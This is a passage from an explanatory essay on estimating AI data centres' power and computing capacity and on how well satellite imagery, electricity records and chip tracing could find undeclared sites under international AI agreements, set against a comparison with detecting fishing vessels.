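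$$\text{IT power}=\frac{\text{cooling units}\times\text{capacity per unit}}{\text{cooling overhead}},\qquad \text{chips}=\frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip}}.$$

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, and the power per chip includes the chip's share of server and network power. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model estimates their capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW.

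Most comparisons are less exact. Where the researchers had another estimate to compare with, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. But they had adjusted the model to fit those cases, so this isn't an independent test. They estimate that 80% of their figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. The model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

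Converting power into computing capacity is harder still, because Epoch AI seldom knows which chips a site contains and infers them from its estimates of what each company owned at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and should have 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. The ratio would rise from about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt to about 2,290. An analyst who applied the ratio from one date to sites with much newer or older chips could misjudge their computing capacity by a factor of nearly three, even with a perfect estimate of their power.

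### What Epoch AI's list covers

Epoch AI's list of AI data centres has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites in November 2025, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026 and put their share at 44%. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%.

The latest figure is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. At 46%, there are 117 unlisted H100-equivalents for every 100 listed. That number falls to 27 at 79% and rises to 233 at 30%. The interval therefore allows an almost ninefold difference in the unlisted amount, which is what a search would be trying to find.

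Most of that amount could be in data centres that no one is hiding. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. It says that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Permits are also harder to find online in some places than in others, and most of the listed sites are American, so applying the list's overall coverage rate to another country could be badly misleading.

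### Unknown sites and unknown uses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), considers how states could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. It treats finding data centres as a separate problem from determining what known ones are being used for.

They divide verification into four tasks. Two concern work that owners declare: checking that they have described it accurately and that the resulting models meet the rules. The other two concern work that owners don't declare. "Compute accounting" checks that the declared uses of a known data centre add up to everything it did. "Data center detection" checks that nobody is hiding a data centre or a large enough collection of chips scattered over many places.

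The tasks need different evidence:

| Evidence | Undeclared site | Undeclared use of a declared site |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Can reveal buildings, cooling and power equipment | Show capacity, but not what the chips compute |
| Electricity records | Can reveal a large, steady load | Show how hard the site is working |
| Chip sales and shipping records | Can reveal chips that no declared site accounts for | Help establish the site's capacity |
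| Monitoring devices on chips or networks | Only work where someone has installed them | Could show whether the work matches the declaration |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Can reveal the location | Can reveal the purpose |

Epoch AI can estimate the Omaha site's power closely enough to match a permit, but lists its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* bases company totals on disclosed power capacity, financial filings and analysts' estimates. These totals show roughly how much computing a developer has, but not what any one building was used for in a given month.

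Electricity consumption is also an imperfect measure of how much a site's chips are used. Epoch AI reports that a site's average consumption is typically 60–80% of its capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Suppose a declared site has 100,000 chips, and its meters imply that 70,000 are working on average, with a margin of error of 5%, or 3,500 chips. The owner could leave that many out of the declaration for months without creating a clear discrepancy, and Baker and colleagues already want to detect work on that scale. They propose several other checks on declared sites, including devices that intercept the data passing between chips, but acknowledge that much of the technology still has to be built or tested.

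Someone who wants to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest. If a regime has a 95% chance of catching undeclared work at a known site but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, its chance of catching a well-informed cheat is 30%. Raising the detection rate at known sites to 99% would not change that. As Baker and colleagues note, this reasoning leaves out a cheat who combines small violations of both kinds.

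To find hidden sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies mainly on tracing chips from the factory onwards and on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. It lists satellite images, inspections of suspect sites and records from companies that supply data centres as "less robust" supplements. It warns that these methods would struggle to detect a well-hidden site whose operators keep good security, or training spread over many small clusters.

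Other proposals make a similar division. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, examined ten methods and separated unauthorised training from unauthorised data centres. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe needs special-purpose hardware in data centres and a jointly verified facility that can run checks without exposing secrets. These would help account for known sites but would not find undeclared ones.

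In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that the proposals paid more attention to monitoring known facilities than to finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also add the task of stopping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites. If that succeeded completely, a search would need to find only the chips that existed when the agreement began. They consider finding hidden capacity the part most likely to fail as the size that matters gets smaller.

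### How large a site has to be

The most concrete figures on detection come from a computer program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. (Attempts of this kind are not new. Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, trained a classifier on images from the Landsat satellites.)

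The break near 10 MW occurs because a facility of that size can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment usually found at a much bigger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest, so a large cooling array beside a small building stands out. At 1 MW, the equipment resembles what a hospital or supermarket uses, and a 0.1 MW facility has no distinctive outward sign.

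The perfect score above 10 MW deserves some caution. If the program had found 30 out of 30 sites, the true detection rate could still be as low as 90%. A detection rate also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings a search would flag. If a program checked a million buildings, 500 of them data centres, and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and someone would have to examine them all. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on one study, and that the operators in it were not trying to hide their sites.

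Electricity records have much the same limits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide (a 70% interval), and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could manage the number above 10 MW, but other businesses also draw a large, steady load. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, averaging 75 MW each. At 0.1 MW, a data centre's electricity use looks like that of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. A site that generates its own electricity might not appear in a utility's records at all, though the generating equipment could itself attract attention.

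A fixed threshold in megawatts also allows more computing power as chips become more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After three years at that rate, 10 MW would support about 41,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, and the work of 100,000 H100s would need only about 32 MW. A search that remained just as good at finding buildings would therefore miss increasing amounts of computing power.

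### Estimates for sites that someone is hiding

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. To bound the size of a hidden cluster, they start from the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had not attributed to a particular company, some of which are in China. They expect that further work could trace all but about a million of these.

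A million is an unreliable upper bound because a large company or a government could put some of its recorded purchases in an unreported building, and the untraced million doesn't include those chips. To rule this out, inspectors would have to match each owner's chips to declared sites.

Estimates that assume this kind of cooperation are more optimistic. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in very large data centres, and the governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

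The remaining 1.5% would still be about 300,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, which is more than the Omaha site holds. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project at the time of the scenario, when the world would have many more chips. That estimate doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project.

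Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that owners could declare. This figure describes how concentrated the chips are, so it can't be used to estimate the chance of finding a large data centre that its owner chose not to declare.

None of these figures measures the probability of finding a deliberately hidden site. A blind trial could measure it for searches by outsiders. A government that knew of 40 data centres in a region, some of them inconspicuous, could give a search team the region's images and electricity records without the addresses. The share the team found at each size would be a measured detection rate, at least for sites as well hidden as those 40. Intelligence agencies may already know more, but as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, outsiders can hardly judge what those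 agencies could find.

### Two searches and the sites both miss

With two separate searches, analysts could also use the dual-system estimate, explained earlier for longliners. Suppose a satellite search of a country finds 60 AI data centres and a search of electricity records finds 50, with 40 on both lists:

| | In electricity records | Not in electricity records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by satellite | 40 | 20 | 60 |
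| Missed by satellite | 10 | 5 (estimated) | 15 (estimated) |
| Total | 50 | 25 (estimated) | 75 (estimated) |

The estimated total is $60\times50/40=75$. Together the searches found 70 different sites, so about five appeared in neither. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 3, which puts the total between 70 and 81.

If there are also 20 sites that neither search could find, because nothing about them stands out in an image or an electricity record, the true total rises to 95. The lists still contain 60 and 50 sites with 40 in common, so the estimate stays at 75 and the interval at 70 to 81. The satellite search still appears to have found 80% of all sites, because it found 40 of the 50 in the electricity records, but it found only 60 of 95, or 63%. Repeating both searches with the same methods would give the same estimate.

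Even when every site is possible to find, size can make the estimate too low, as vessel length did for the longliners. The 60, 50 and 40 might break down like this:

| | Satellite | Electricity | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites | 38 | 36 | 34 | 40 |
| Small sites | 22 | 14 | 6 | 51 |

Estimating the groups separately gives about 92 sites instead of 75, but the figure for small sites depends on only six matches and has a standard error of about 14. Missing matches also raises the estimate. If analysts overlooked four of the 40 matches because the permits named subsidiaries they didn't recognise, the original estimate would be 83.

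This calculation wouldn't work with Epoch AI's own sources, because its researchers use news reports to decide which images to examine and use images to confirm what they read. The second list has to come from people who didn't use the first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on what companies publish, but its study draws on Epoch AI's project, so comparing the two would reveal little about the data centres both had missed.

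Richardson, Yi and colleagues assembled a separate dataset of 775 data centre projects outside the United States for *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. This might be a better candidate, but two lists compiled from public information can easily depend on the same announcements. Arnold (2026), in *AI data center build advances at full speed*, reports 831 data centre sites under construction at the end of September 2025, with a total capacity of more than 23 gigawatts, or an average of about 28 MW each. That count covers data centres in general, so a site missing from Epoch AI's list might have no AI chips.

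Even a correct count of sites would leave the total amount of computing uncertain, because sites differ in size. Five missed sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each would hold 50,000, a quarter of the capacity of Google's Omaha site. If one of the five were as large as Omaha, it would hold more than the other four combined.

### Fishing vessels and data centres compared

| | Industrial fishing vessels | AI data centres |
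|---|---|---|
| Number of units | Roughly 28,000 detected at any moment in the waters that Paolo and colleagues mapped | Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW in 2023 |
| Concentration | Activity spread over many vessels | 86 sites held about 44% of AI computing power in September 2026 |
| Physical visibility | Small and moving, seen for an instant | Large sites visible for years, small ones much like other buildings |
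| Ability to move or rent | The vessel can leave | The building stays, but its owner can move chips and users can rent elsewhere |
| Motive to hide | Competition, danger or illegal fishing | Mostly commercial today, possibly much stronger under an agreement |

In several ways, a large data centre should be easier to find than a trawler. A trawler that radar misses on Monday may be 200 kilometres away by the next pass, but a data centre takes months or years to build and then stays put. Free satellite images can show land being cleared long before any chips arrive. The project also needs equipment suppliers, construction workers and a lot of electricity, all of which can leave evidence. Ten independent searches, each with a 20% chance of recognising a site, would find it 89% of the time. Repeated searches of the same site help less because they aren't independent. A building that resembles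 a warehouse in one image will probably resemble one in the next nine.

Concentrated ownership also helps. The five largest owners' share of AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Inspectors could account for most of the world's AI chips by dealing with a handful of companies, whereas a fisheries authority that inspected the five largest fishing companies would still know very little about small boats off Bangladesh.

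An AI agreement may require finding particular sites, and an estimate that is accurate on average can still miss them. Missing 1% of the world's fishing hours would hardly affect an assessment of a fish stock, but 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, about as many as the Omaha site contains, and they could all belong to one secret project. Some proposed thresholds are also far below what satellites can recognise. One of the eight agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require monitoring clusters of more than 16 H100s, whereas outside searches become unreliable below about 10,000.

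Computing work is also easier to move than a data centre. A developer who wants to avoid attention might rent chips in another country, in data centres that are all on a public map. The verifier would then know where the data centres are but not what they are being used for, and satellite images would not show this. In fishing, by contrast, a captain who charters another boat still has to take it to the fishing ground.

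A stronger motive to hide data centres also makes today's evidence less useful for estimating undeclared ones. Analysts learned to recognise data centres from sites that belong mostly to companies with little reason to hide them, and some owners publicise their sites. Under an agreement, a government hiding a site would know which features analysts look for. The detection rate for declared sites could then greatly overstate the rate for undeclared ones, just as AIS-equipped vessels can be a poor guide to vessels that avoid tracking. Coverage rates estimated before the agreement might therefore stop being useful as soon as it took effect.

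Even uncertain detection can discourage cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies an idea from cryptography that a party that wants to stay hidden will refrain from cheating if the chance of detection times the penalty for being caught exceeds the expected gain. If the penalty were four times the gain, a detection chance above 25% would be enough. A search with a mediocre detection rate could therefore be quite valuable. But a government that expected a decisive advantage from a secret project might accept a much higher chance of being caught, and it would act on its own estimate of that chance, which outsiders can't observe.

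### Predicting the computing at unlisted sites

No published study appears to have used known AI data centres to predict the computing power of unlisted ones, in the way that Marsaglia and colleagues used tracked trawlers to predict untracked fishing. The closest work covers separate parts of the method. Epoch AI's cooling model estimates a site's power and computing capacity from what an analyst can see, but the analyst has to find the site first. Clymer's program recognises large data centres, but it hasn't produced a worldwide count of unlisted ones.

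Someone could combine the parts by first searching a region where almost every site is known, to measure the detection rate at each size, and then searching a region with few listings. Suppose the second search flags 30 unlisted sites, and 25 of them contain AI chips and average 40 MW of IT power. If the detection rate is 80%, the region has about 31 such sites, with a total of 1,250 MW. That is about 1 million H100-equivalents at Omaha's present ratio of H100-equivalents to power, or 2.9 million at its projected 2028 ratio.

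The estimate would depend more on the choice of ratio than on the satellite data. An analyst could learn the ratio from American sites, but if the second region were under export controls, its data centres might have older or less efficient chips. Smuggled chips could also make some sites much more powerful than their neighbours without changing how they looked. It is just as hard to tell from above how many of the 30 flagged sites have AI chips, so visiting a random sample of them would help with both problems. However, inspectors would need permission to enter, and the owners with the most to hide might be more likely to refuse.
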